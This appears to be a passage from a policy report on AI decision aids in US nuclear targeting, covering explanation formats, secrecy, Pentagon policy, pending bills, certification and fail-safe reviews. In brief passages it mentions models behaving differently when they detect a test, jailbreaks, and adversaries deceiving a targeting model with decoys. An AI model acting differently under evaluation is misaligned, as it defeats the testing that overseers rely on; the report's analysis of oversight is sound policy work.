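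Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most of the neurons, the individual units of a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older image model were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the model's design, 99% to 100% of them were. Even if the hypothesis is right, knowing what each neuron responds to does not by itself explain why a system that combines thousands of them put a particular shed on a target list.

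Using the tool also requires access to the model. Anthropic released the tool's code, along with versions for several open models, whose weights anyone can download. A military tester could use the tool on one of those models, but would need the supplier's help to use it on a closed model.

### One recommendation in three forms

Suppose the aid nominates the shed on the coastal road, and the commander sees one of these displays:

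- **A bare score:** "Launcher shelter, 0.83."
- **Calibrated confidence with dated sources:** "Of 100 buildings checked on this coast with similar scores, 20 were shelters. Image: 3 May, 04:12. Radio intercept: 2 May. Last analyst check: eleven months ago. Against: a two-year-old report describes a fish warehouse."
- **A fluent paragraph:** "This building is very likely a shelter for mobile missiles. Recent vehicle activity and nearby radio traffic point to continued use, and the coastal road would let launchers disperse quickly. We recommend prompt action."

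| What the commander might check | Bare score | Calibrated confidence with dated sources | Fluent paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely the label is to be right | Cannot check; 0.83 looks like 83% | About 20%, with a margin of eight percentage points | "Very likely", with no figure |
| Age of the evidence | Not shown | Dates given | "Recent" |
| Contrary evidence | Not shown | The warehouse report | Not mentioned |
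| Whether the image and the intercept are independent | Cannot check | Only if the display also lists the programs that handled each | Cannot check |
| Reasons for acting now | None given | None given | The launchers might leave; no mention of the harm if the label is wrong |

The paragraph gives the commander the most reasons, but they are also the hardest to check. Its observations could all be true, since vehicles did visit the shed and someone nearby did use a radio. It is misleading mainly because it omits the warehouse report and describes a 20% chance as "very likely". A commander with time could ask which vehicles visited and when, but nothing in the paragraph suggests that this would be worthwhile.

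The dated display takes more work to produce because analysts must first check 100 buildings by other means. It could also overwhelm a commander, who would have 200 facts to read if it listed five for each of 40 targets. The display might therefore start with only the chance that each label is right and the strongest evidence against it.

Two of the experiments on AI advice give some support to showing sources rather than arguments. In one, sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers. In the labelling experiment, wrong answers did more damage when people also saw the model's evidence and reasoning. Neither experiment involved commanders or targets, so the size of the effects might be quite different in a headquarters.

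An explanation can help on average and still be dangerous in a crisis. Suppose it raises users' accuracy by *g* percentage points when the model is right and lowers it by *l* points when the model is wrong. If the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the explanation improves overall accuracy only if

(1 − *e*) × *g* > *e* × *l*, which means *e* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

In the labelling experiment, the model's wrong answers lowered the performance of people who saw its reasoning by the equivalent of about 12 points. Assuming the explanation improved performance by two points when the model was right, it would help overall only if the model was wrong in fewer than one case in seven. A tester might find a clear benefit in peacetime, when errors are rare, but the same explanation could do harm once jamming or deception had made errors common. The error rate would need to be even lower if following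 wrong advice is worse than rejecting right advice.

### Is more transparency always safer?

The usual argument for openness is that it helps more people find mistakes and hold officials to account. *AI In The Line Of Fire* adds that transparency helps people notice when an enemy has manipulated a model or when its behaviour has drifted. It also argues that civilian political oversight depends on public institutions being able to see how a system came to recommend using nuclear weapons. These are strong reasons to inform operators, testers and legislators, but they do not justify giving an enemy the same information.

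The simplicity of the scorecard for missile shelters helps an officer check a nomination, but it would help an enemy just as much. The enemy could drive heavy vehicles past an empty shed and leave a radio transmitting inside, which would earn the five points needed for a nomination. It could also hide a real launcher by keeping the radio silent. A published table of error rates would show the enemy the conditions in which the aid makes the most errors.

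Disclosure can also alarm a rival. In December 2023, Bloomberg reported that Australia, Britain and the United States would test AI on sonar data to help crews track Chinese submarines. Su and colleagues list the test among activities that might be provocative or destabilising. News of such a tool may reassure allies but alarm China, which relies partly on submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If Chinese leaders came to doubt that the submarines could survive, they might plan to launch missiles on warning of an attack, which would leave less time to discover a false alarm.

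Secrecy also makes faults in an aid easier to miss, because fewer people can examine it, and an enemy may still find them through spying or experiment. Cryptographers usually design a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything but the key, which users can change in seconds. A targeting model has no such key, so if its weights leak, the enemy can try out decoys on its own copy until the armed forces replace the model, and retraining and retesting may take months. This is a reason both to protect the weights and to test the aid on the assumption that an enemy already has them.

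Governments can avoid much of this conflict by publishing rules and procedures while restricting access to models and data. A state could announce that no AI may decide which missile alerts officers see, that a named commander must approve any strike near another country's nuclear forces, and that staff regularly practise working without the aid. A rival who believed these statements would have less to fear and would learn little about how to deceive the software. Only cleared testers and legislators would see the weights, training images, detection thresholds and detailed error rates. The public could still learn who tested the aid and whether it passed.

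Some procedures also need protection from disclosure. If an aid stops giving recommendations whenever jamming passes a certain level, an enemy who knew the level could stop the recommendations by jamming above it. The state could disclose that the aid has such a limit and that staff have practised an alternative, while keeping the level secret.

A public rule also has to mean the same thing to readers in other countries. Su and colleagues report that in China "NC3" refers mainly to the software and applications of command-and-control technical systems, which is narrower than the American meaning. Chinese and American readers could therefore understand a promise to keep AI out of "NC3" differently. A state making such a promise would do better to list the functions it covers. Rivals might still be unable to verify that the state had kept its promise.

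## What United States law and Pentagon policy require

No published American law forbids the armed forces from using AI in choosing nuclear targets. The rules that apply to AI decision aids come from Pentagon policy and a few sections of the annual defence authorisation acts. Most of these rules cover something narrower, such as weapons that choose their own targets or the execution of a launch order. In 2026 members of Congress proposed stricter rules.

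The Pentagon must follow a statute until Congress changes it. Its staff must also follow department directives, but the department's leaders can waive or rewrite them. A bill has no legal force until both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto.

### The 2020 ethical principles

On 24 February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which require its systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For a system to be traceable, relevant staff must have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". A governable system has "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences", and people can "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate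 unintended behavior".

The wording on traceability concerns how engineers built and documented a system, and it supports tracing where the data came from. It does not mention a decision record, so a command could meet it without logging what an aid recommended on a given day. The wording on governability would help if an aid malfunctioned. It would help less if the aid worked as designed but left a good option off its list, because nobody would notice a reason to switch it off.

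The Pentagon's 2026 leadership gives the principles less weight in practice. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January put speed first, on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a new policy requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order containing the policy implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company.

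If suppliers must accept any lawful use of their models, only the law and the Pentagon's own rules, not the suppliers' terms, can keep a model out of nuclear targeting.

The Pentagon does not seem to have publicly withdrawn the principles, and Congress has since given them some support in law. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that a new framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI must cover compliance with them. But if the Pentagon rewrote the principles, the framework might apply the new version. Sen. Adam Schiff's bill on lethal operations would prevent this for the weapons it covers by defining the principles as those in effect on 1 January 2025.

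### Why Directive 3000.09 leaves out most decision aids

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last revised publicly in January 2023. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, according to the definitions quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and undergo rigorous testing.

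Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that this standard requires a person to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require manual control, so the weapon can operate by itself after that decision.

The directive may not cover a program that only ranks targets on a planner's screen, because it defines semi-autonomous weapons as weapon systems that engage targets once somebody activates them. The definition includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention and prioritize selected targets, which is much of what a decision aid does. The same recognition model could therefore be covered inside a missile's guidance system but not on the computer of the officer who decides where to send the missile.

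In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) observes that the directive's categories depend on who selects the target. That test works poorly when a person formally selects from a software-generated list. It is also hard to apply to a platform like Maven, where a soldier's approval might set off an automated sequence from sensor to weapon. A lawyer could argue that the platform and the missile together form one semi-autonomous weapon system, or that the platform is just office software.

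Even if that argument succeeded, the added safeguards would be limited. The directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before deployment, but most semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. For other weapons, the deputy defense secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need".

#### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September, and to review it every year. No public account of a new text seems to have appeared. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, which reported the order, criticised the 2023 version for lacking specific testing protocols for AI.

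According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that nobody, including a supplier, can disable, degrade or modify an AI system without prior approval if American forces depend on it. This would guard against unannounced updates to a decision aid by its supplier, but it does not require anyone to retest the aid after an approved change.

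### Section 1638 and "positive human actions"

The closest thing to a US law on AI in nuclear weapons is section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, enacted in December 2024. In it, Congress declared that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It named three things to protect: the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

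A positive human action is something a person must do before the process can continue, such as turning a key. A system that launched missiles unless somebody stopped it within five minutes would violate the principle, because it could launch them without anyone acting.

The phrase "in execution of" limits the principle to actions after the president's decision. Two officers turning their keys would satisfy the requirement even if software had chosen every target in the war plan and written the briefing that persuaded the president to use it. The words on validating communications may matter more for current projects, because they are relevant to any AI that checks whether an order is genuine.

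Section 1638 is stronger than a Pentagon policy in that no official can revoke it. But it is a statement of policy that uses the word "should", and it does not specify who must approve an AI system, what tests the system must pass or what happens if somebody ignores the policy. Congress would have to enforce it through hearings and the budget.

### What the 2026 act added

The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains the most detailed duties now in force. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to create a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, security and the ethical principles. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the team was due by 1 June 2026, its framework is due by 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. An aid already in use when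 the act passed could therefore run for two years before anyone had to assess it.

A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Maven qualifies, with more than 100,000 users. A planning aid for a small nuclear staff might not, although an error in it could do far more harm than one in a widely used email-writing program. Basumallik and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, warning that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few users. They want Congress to ask how the Pentagon plans to assess those systems.

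The Congressional Research Service's summary of Section 1512 gives no such threshold. The section requires a security and governance policy for all AI used in the department, covering threats such as poisoned data, unauthorised access and "jailbreaks", which are inputs that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The law therefore more clearly requires the department to protect a small nuclear decision aid from hackers than to assess whether its advice is good.

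Section 1061, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under the directive "or any successor directive". The notice must give the reason for the waiver, the system it covers and how long it should last. It must be unclassified, but can have a classified annex. Earlier acts required yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029 and a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive.

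All three reporting duties depend on the directive's definitions. An aid that the directive does not cover needs no waiver, so Congress could receive every required notice without learning of a program that ranks nuclear targets.

Another section provides for a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI. The committee's report, due by 31 January 2027, must propose guardrails to "maintain appropriate human decision-making". As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed, though the Pentagon was not required to announce it.

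### The 2026 proposals compared

Members of Congress introduced at least six bills on military AI between March and July 2026. The table compares three of them with the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved for the fiscal 2027 authorisation act.

| Provision | Gillibrand, S. 4656 | Schiff, S. 4697 | Slotkin, S. 4113 | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 June | 8 June | 17 March | Approved 10 June |
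| Nuclear launch | No AI to execute a launch or detonation | A person must stay in the chain of decisions | No AI to execute a launch or detonation | No AI for the decision to launch or detonate |
| Nuclear targeting | No AI for selecting targets | No separate ban | No ban | No ban |
| Records | Logs good enough for an investigation | Target data, decision logic and operators' actions | Not a main feature | Target data and logic |
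| Senior approval | In writing, for all high-consequence uses | Two joint reviews, for some weapons | Defense secretary, for waivers | Puts the directive's reviews into law |
| Notice to Congress | 15 days before first use, or 48 hours after in extraordinary circumstances | Reports twice a year | Notice of waivers | Not settled by published accounts |

The launch bans are worded similarly but differ in scope. Slotkin and Gillibrand would forbid AI in *executing* a launch. That could rule out software that composes the launch message or picks its route after the president has decided, a use Maj. Gen. Neuman called necessary. The committee's ban concerns the *decision*, so it would probably allow that software. Read broadly, it might forbid a language model's summary that helps a president choose, since that is arguably AI used for a decision to launch. The committee more likely meant that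 AI must not make the decision itself.

#### Gillibrand's targeting ban

Only Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would ban AI from nuclear targeting. Section 6 forbids the department to use AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". But section 3 lists the same use as a high-consequence application, which a senior official may approve if it meets certain conditions. A Pentagon lawyer would probably conclude that the ban prevails, since approval under one section does not remove a prohibition in another. The drafters could avoid the dispute by deleting nuclear target selection from the list in section 3.

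The meaning of "selection" is also unclear. If an aid ranks 400 sites and an officer chooses from the top 50, the officer has arguably used AI "for the selection of targets", which the ban prohibits. But the bill's list of high-consequence uses separately includes AI "in support of" lethal targeting, including "target recommendation". Because the nuclear ban doesn't mention recommendation, a lawyer could argue that it covers only software that makes the final choice. The bill's general policy that AI may support "prioritization" and "recommendations" but may not replace accountable human judgment would strengthen that argument.

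For permitted high-consequence uses, the bill comes closer than the others to requiring human control in the full sense. An under secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior would have to confirm in writing that the department had:

- tested the system in realistic conditions, including against an adversary where feasible
- documented its known limits, assumptions and ways of failing
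- prepared fallback procedures
- set up logs and continuous monitoring

Each system would also need a named decision-maker, or a chain of them, trained in how it can fail and with the "practical ability" to override it. They would have access to the information needed to understand important recommendations, but only "to the extent technically feasible". A supplier of a large language model could argue that very little of this information is feasible to provide.

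The Pentagon must notify Congress only before the first use of a *category* of application. If it defined a category as broadly as "target recommendation", one notice might cover every such product it ever deployed.

The bill would also require suppliers of the most advanced models to report theft of model weights or tampering with training data within 72 hours, and serious new vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model, such as deception, within seven days. Congress would be told within another week.

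#### Schiff's exemption for systems that are not weapons

Schiff's bill has the most precise record-keeping clause. It would require records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions that identify the accountable commander and are detailed enough for a review after an attack. Weapons whose algorithms or intended targets change materially would need a new review. Testers may also check whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation, but the bill would not require this.

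The design and record-keeping duties apply only to weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". Section 10 also exempts autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapons. A stand-alone decision aid would therefore fall outside these duties, even though the quoted verbs describe its functions well.

The exemption might also weaken the bill's nuclear clause. Section 7 forbids using AI to remove a person from the chain of decisions for actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", including nuclear ones. This wording matches STRATCOM's 2025 promise to Congress, and both cover warning and planning as well as launch. But section 10 exempts the same non-weapon systems from section 7, so the clause would cover a planning aid too simple to count as semi-autonomous but not one that does count.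 The bill would then regulate the less autonomous program more strictly, which its sponsor is unlikely to want.

#### Slotkin's bill and two other approaches

Sen. Elissa Slotkin's bill is the narrowest. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* reports that the defense secretary could waive the bill's limit on autonomous lethal force for up to a year at a time, but not its ban on AI executing a nuclear launch. Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) lists no progress on the bill after its introduction.

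Sen. Mark Kelly's bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 4682, includes a duty to preserve human judgment that covers any autonomous weapon system "or artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, acquires or operates. A ranking program is clearly an AI capability, so the duty would apply whether or not the program counts as a weapon.

In July, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a House bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source that does not rely on AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would give officers some of the independent information they need to judge an aid's advice. Such a check might have identified the school at Minab if somebody had compared the target with a recent photograph, but not if the other source was the same outdated database.

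The requirement would last only five years. The bill's more general rule is weak because it accepts "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so the Pentagon could choose the least demanding of the three.

### The fiscal 2027 authorisation act

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so a clause in it has a much better chance of becoming law than a separate bill. The separate bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first.

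The Senate committee's text largely follows a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, apparently the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), and incorporates much of Kelly's bill. The Republican majority accepted the text, and the committee reported the whole authorisation bill to the Senate on 15 June as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The text limits the Pentagon's uses of autonomy and AI but also urges it to "maximize uses" of them.

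According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to allow people to supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The committee barred AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" but did not adopt Gillibrand's ban on using it for nuclear targeting. Under the committee's text, AI could draw up the whole target list as long as a person decided whether to attack. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the text would also bar AI from applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That would put the directive's flexible phrase into law.

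The House version would require less, giving the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and include procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. Unlike the 2023 directive, this requirement covers "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous ones, but only where force is involved. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the full Senate had not yet passed its committee's version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

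The next step was a combined text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), stamped 8 December 2026, 5:30 p.m. It appears to be a negotiated compromise, since it includes a joint explanatory statement and added divisions on the State Department, intelligence and water projects. At that stage it was a draft for introduction in the House, with no bill number yet. Neither chamber had passed it, so it had no legal force.

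Its first two titles, on procurement and research, contain neither the Senate committee's launch ban nor its rules on autonomous weapons, though they do include a trial of automated data-security tools for AI systems. The ban may still be in a later title, where such clauses usually appear. The 2026 act's main AI provisions are in Title XV, and section 1638 of the 2025 act is in Title XVI. Until the launch ban appears in a later title of the agreed bill, it is only a committee proposal.

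### One target-ranking aid under each rule

Suppose STRATCOM gives 60 planners a decision aid that is not connected to any weapon. The aid scores 400 enemy sites by how much destroying each would weaken the enemy's nuclear forces, then displays the top 50. A colonel chooses 20 of them for a new strike option, other officers assign weapons to those sites, and the commander approves the plan.

| Rule | Force | What it would demand | What it would not demand |
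|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | Pentagon policy | Staff who understand the aid, auditable methods, a way to switch it off | A record of each ranking |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Nothing, because the aid is not a weapon system | Testing or senior review |
| Section 1638 | Law, as a statement of policy | A person's action to carry out the president's order | A person's choice of targets |
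| 2026 act, section 1512 | Law | Protection against tampering and poisoned data | Sound rankings |
| 2026 act, section 1533 | Law | A standard assessment, if 500 people used the aid | An assessment by 2028 for an aid with 60 users |
| 2026 act, section 1061 | Law | Nothing, because no waiver is needed | Notice to Congress |
| Gillibrand | Bill | Removal of the aid, or senior approval and logs if ranking is not selection | A notice for each new product in an existing category |
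| Schiff | Bill | Perhaps a person in the planning chain | Records of the ranking |
| Slotkin | Bill | Nothing until launch | Any limit on the ranking |
| Senate committee | Committee proposal | No AI in the launch decision; perhaps some human oversight of the aid | Removal of AI from targeting |

Current rules would allow the aid with very few conditions. If it ranked a hospital as a command bunker, none of the rules in the table that are already law would require a log from which the colonel could later learn why. STRATCOM may have stricter internal procedures, but those are secret.

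Small changes to the aid could change which rules apply. If STRATCOM offered the same ranking as a feature of Maven, it would be part of a system with well over 500 users, which the Pentagon would have to assess by January 2028. The assessment could still leave out a feature that only 60 people use. If engineers connected the aid to missiles so that the colonel's choice sent the target data straight to them, it would look much more like part of a semi-autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 and the main duties in Schiff's bill might then apply.

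None of the rules would clearly require anyone to look at the 350 sites that the aid left off the screen. Gillibrand's bill comes closest, because it would require the named decision-maker to have the information needed to understand the basis for important recommendations. A lawyer could argue that this information includes what the aid discarded, but the bill is not explicit about this.

Congress could settle most of these doubts with words already in the two bills. If the ban in Gillibrand's bill used Schiff's verbs and applied to any AI that helps to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage" nuclear targets, it would clearly cover the ranking aid. It would also stop planners from using AI to check a human-made list for hospitals, if the software's advice to add or remove a target counted as a recommendation. Legislators who wanted to keep that check would have to write an exception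 for it and decide who tests the software it permits.

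## Certification, independent testing and outside review

Even if the law permits some AI in nuclear planning, someone must be able to reject a particular product. Several offices in the US armed forces have long had that power over products used in nuclear weapons. They approve equipment and software, check the staff who handle them and review changes in advance. Their rules assume that engineers can read a program line by line. The rules also cover the weapon system far more thoroughly than the software that helps planners choose its targets.

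### What nuclear certification covers

Nuclear certification is formal approval that equipment, software and people meet the safety, security and reliability standards for nuclear missions. The Air Force, which owns the bombers and land-based missiles, publishes much of its process. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), which the service amended in March 2026, allows only certified items in nuclear operations and divides the work among several offices:

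- The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center confirms that an aircraft or missile is compatible with the warhead it carries.
- The Air Force Safety Center checks the design against nuclear safety criteria.
- The under secretary of defense for acquisition approves the safety rules for operating the weapon.
- A technical office approves the written procedures for crews and mechanics.
- The command that will use the system trains its people, and the first unit has to earn a "Ready" rating in an inspection.

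A project may need only some of these approvals, but each office can hold it up by withholding its own.

The process serves four Pentagon standards, which require measures to prevent accidental nuclear explosions, unauthorised arming or launch, inadvertent arming or launch, and poor security. All four concern the "never" half of the always/never demand, which is that weapons never detonate by accident or without authorisation. A weapon could meet all four standards even if an aid recommended the wrong building and the president then ordered the strike.

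### Could a learned model pass?

The most detailed public rules for nuclear software are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020). For the most sensitive programs, an organisation outside the developer's company must verify the developer's work, and it must be independent in management, funding and technical methods. The developer may not hire former verifiers for the same program for at least three years. Verifiers also keep their test procedures from the developer. This precaution suits AI well because a model that has seen a test in training may pass it without being any safer.

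The manual counts data files and configuration files as software, so a model's weights and standing instructions would presumably qualify. A model with fixed weights satisfies the ban on self-modifying code, but one that kept learning in use would not. Verifiers could also compare the copy in service with the approved copy bit by bit, which would reveal a change to even a single weight.

Other rules would be much harder to meet. Source code has to be "intelligible and easily audited", but nobody can audit billions of weights in that way. Verifiers are supposed to rebuild the program themselves and confirm that it matches the developer's version. For a large model, the nearest equivalent is to repeat the training, which would be extremely expensive and would probably produce slightly different weights.

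The manual's strictest review has to establish that a system performs only its authorised functions "and nothing else". Verifiers can do this for a program that passes on an arming signal under a short list of conditions. But nobody can list what a language model should do with every intelligence report it might receive, so verifiers would have nothing to check its behaviour against. They could measure how often it fails under stated conditions, but that would not show that it performs only its authorised functions.

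Proprietary models face another obstacle because developers may use commercial software only if its source code is available and they have reviewed it to the level that certification requires. A supplier that kept its model secret would therefore fail before testing. A program office can request a deviation from any rule, so a learned model is not completely barred, but it would need so many deviations that the certificate would give little assurance.

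#### Frequent updates

Many software firms release small changes continuously, sometimes several times a day. The manual forbids this for nuclear critical software, which can affect signals that ready a weapon for use or make it safe. Other software on the same weapon system can change often if it cannot affect the critical software. This frequently updated software may receive data from the critical software but may not send it any input.

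A similar rule would work for AI. An aid that its supplier updated every week would be allowed to read the status of nuclear forces but not to send anything to the systems that control them.

However, a person can carry information across that barrier. The manual exempts aircraft mission-planning software from nuclear safety design certification because "the operator establishes human intent by entering targeting data". An officer could type in coordinates that an AI aid chose. This manual would not require anyone to examine the aid, even though independent verifiers would have examined the software that carries the coordinates through the aircraft.

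The exemption is reasonable if the officer has judged the target, but typing in the first line of a ranked list is evidence only that a person was present.

### Two people, reliable people and controlled changes

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* explains that under the two-person rule, nobody can launch or detonate a nuclear weapon alone. The Air Force's software manual has a similar-sounding rule that software needs two distinct human affirmations before the final launch or release, but one operator may give both. The two affirmations guard against an accidental button press, whereas the two-person rule guards against one rogue or confused individual.

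Neither rule helps when both officers believe the same mistaken assessment, because they can then turn their keys in good faith. A two-person rule would be more useful among engineers. A command could require two people from different organisations to approve any change to an aid's weights, instructions or data, so that one employee of the supplier could not secretly alter its advice.

**Personnel reliability.** The Pentagon screens people who work with nuclear weapons and continues to observe them. A commander can suspend someone whose health, drinking or behaviour raises doubts. The Air Force includes this screening in the operational half of certification. Screening everyone who helped to build a commercial model would be impractical, since the training data alone may come from millions of people, but the Pentagon could screen the much smaller group who can change the copy that planners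 use.

Nobody can fully specify a person, so the armed forces screen people by watching how they behave over time and removing them from duty at the first serious sign of trouble. The same approach suits a learned model, which nobody can fully specify either, better than a line-by-line review does. But an update can change a model in minutes, far faster than an officer with a good ten-year record is likely to change. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Observation would therefore have to start again after each update and include checks that look like ordinary work.

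Before modifying a nuclear system, its program manager writes an impact statement that describes the change and estimates its effect on the system's certification. The Department of the Air Force sends the statement to the certifying offices, which decide what the manager must retest or reply that no action is necessary. A master list shows which items are certified.

This works only if somebody recognises that a change has happened. Replacing a computer is an obvious change, but rewording an aid's standing instructions might look like clerical work. In Touchent's experiment, one added sentence more than doubled a model's rate of recommending nuclear launch. Software could detect such changes by comparing the fingerprints of the weights, instructions and data sources with the approved ones each time the aid starts. If any differed, the aid would not run until an engineer had filed a statement.

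### The Pentagon's testing office

Operational testing is more important than certification for a decision aid, because a model with few errors may still mislead tired staff. Certification mainly covers whether a system is safe to connect to a nuclear weapon, while operational testing covers whether the people who will use it can do their jobs with it in realistic conditions.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983, oversees such tests and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The Senate committee's text for the 2027 defense bill would make the office responsible for checking that AI systems work as expected against "adaptive adversaries". But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink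 to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its earlier size. There seems to be no public figure for how many of the remaining staff can test a learned model.

A budget cut may not reduce the number of testers by the same share, but the effect of losing testers is easy to estimate. If an evaluation takes 72 months of one person's work, twelve testers can finish it in six months, while four would need 18. The four could meet the six-month deadline only by testing fewer conditions, such as by leaving out jamming or the night shift.

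The armed services and the Pentagon's AI office could do some of the work instead. They know the systems well, but they may also be responsible for buying them or making the project succeed. The Air Force's rules for nuclear software show how far reviewers can be separated from those responsibilities. For example, verifiers who find signs of sabotage report them directly to the Safety Center.

### Fail-safe reviews

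Each of these checks covers one system. A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of nuclear and related systems for ways that nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authorisation. Because the review covers more than one system, reviewers can trace an error from an intelligence office to a president's briefing, including through steps that require no certification.

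#### The Kirkpatrick review and its successor

The first American review took place as the Cold War ended. At Senator Sam Nunn's urging, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a committee under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, credits the committee with more than 50 steps in 1992 to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use.

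Most of the committee's report is still classified. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes how the committee's members protected their independence. They heard from authorities outside government, took account of disagreement with their own study groups' results, and used red teams, which attack a plan to expose its weaknesses.

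The committee considered coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea, and there is good evidence that the Navy finished adding them to its missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. This is the clearest result of the committee's work, and a substantial achievement for a body that could only give advice. The committee also studied devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch, but little is public about what it recommended or whether the Pentagon acted on it. It is similarly hard for outsiders to learn what happened to the rest of the committee's advice.

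Congress ordered the next review three decades later, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022, and told the Pentagon to conduct it similarly. It covered nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*. The reviewers finished in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, but no public version of their findings seems to have appeared. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers examined any AI aid, what they recommended or how much the Pentagon has carried out.

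#### The case for including AI

*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Isabelle Williams, Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) calls for new reviews in every nuclear-armed state. Williams argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment stays central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. Most people who build advanced models do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand the models.

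Her argument is strongest on scope. Like Shanahan, she sees much of the risk outside nuclear command systems, and few other institutions have a mandate to examine the whole path that information takes from an analyst's screen to a leader's briefing. The 2024 review, however thorough, also predates Maven's rapid growth in 2026.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. If a supplier released a new version every two months and reviewers met every five years, the reviewers could not approve each of the 30 versions released between reviews. They could instead examine the people who approve updates, by sampling past updates and asking who tested each one, who objected and whether anyone ever refused approval. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) also argues for regular reviews, and Andreasen wants American presidents to make them a permanent process.

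### Three other proposals

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a common risk assessment written by STRATCOM, the research agency DARPA, the agency responsible for warheads, and the Pentagon offices for nuclear deterrence and for policy. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it.

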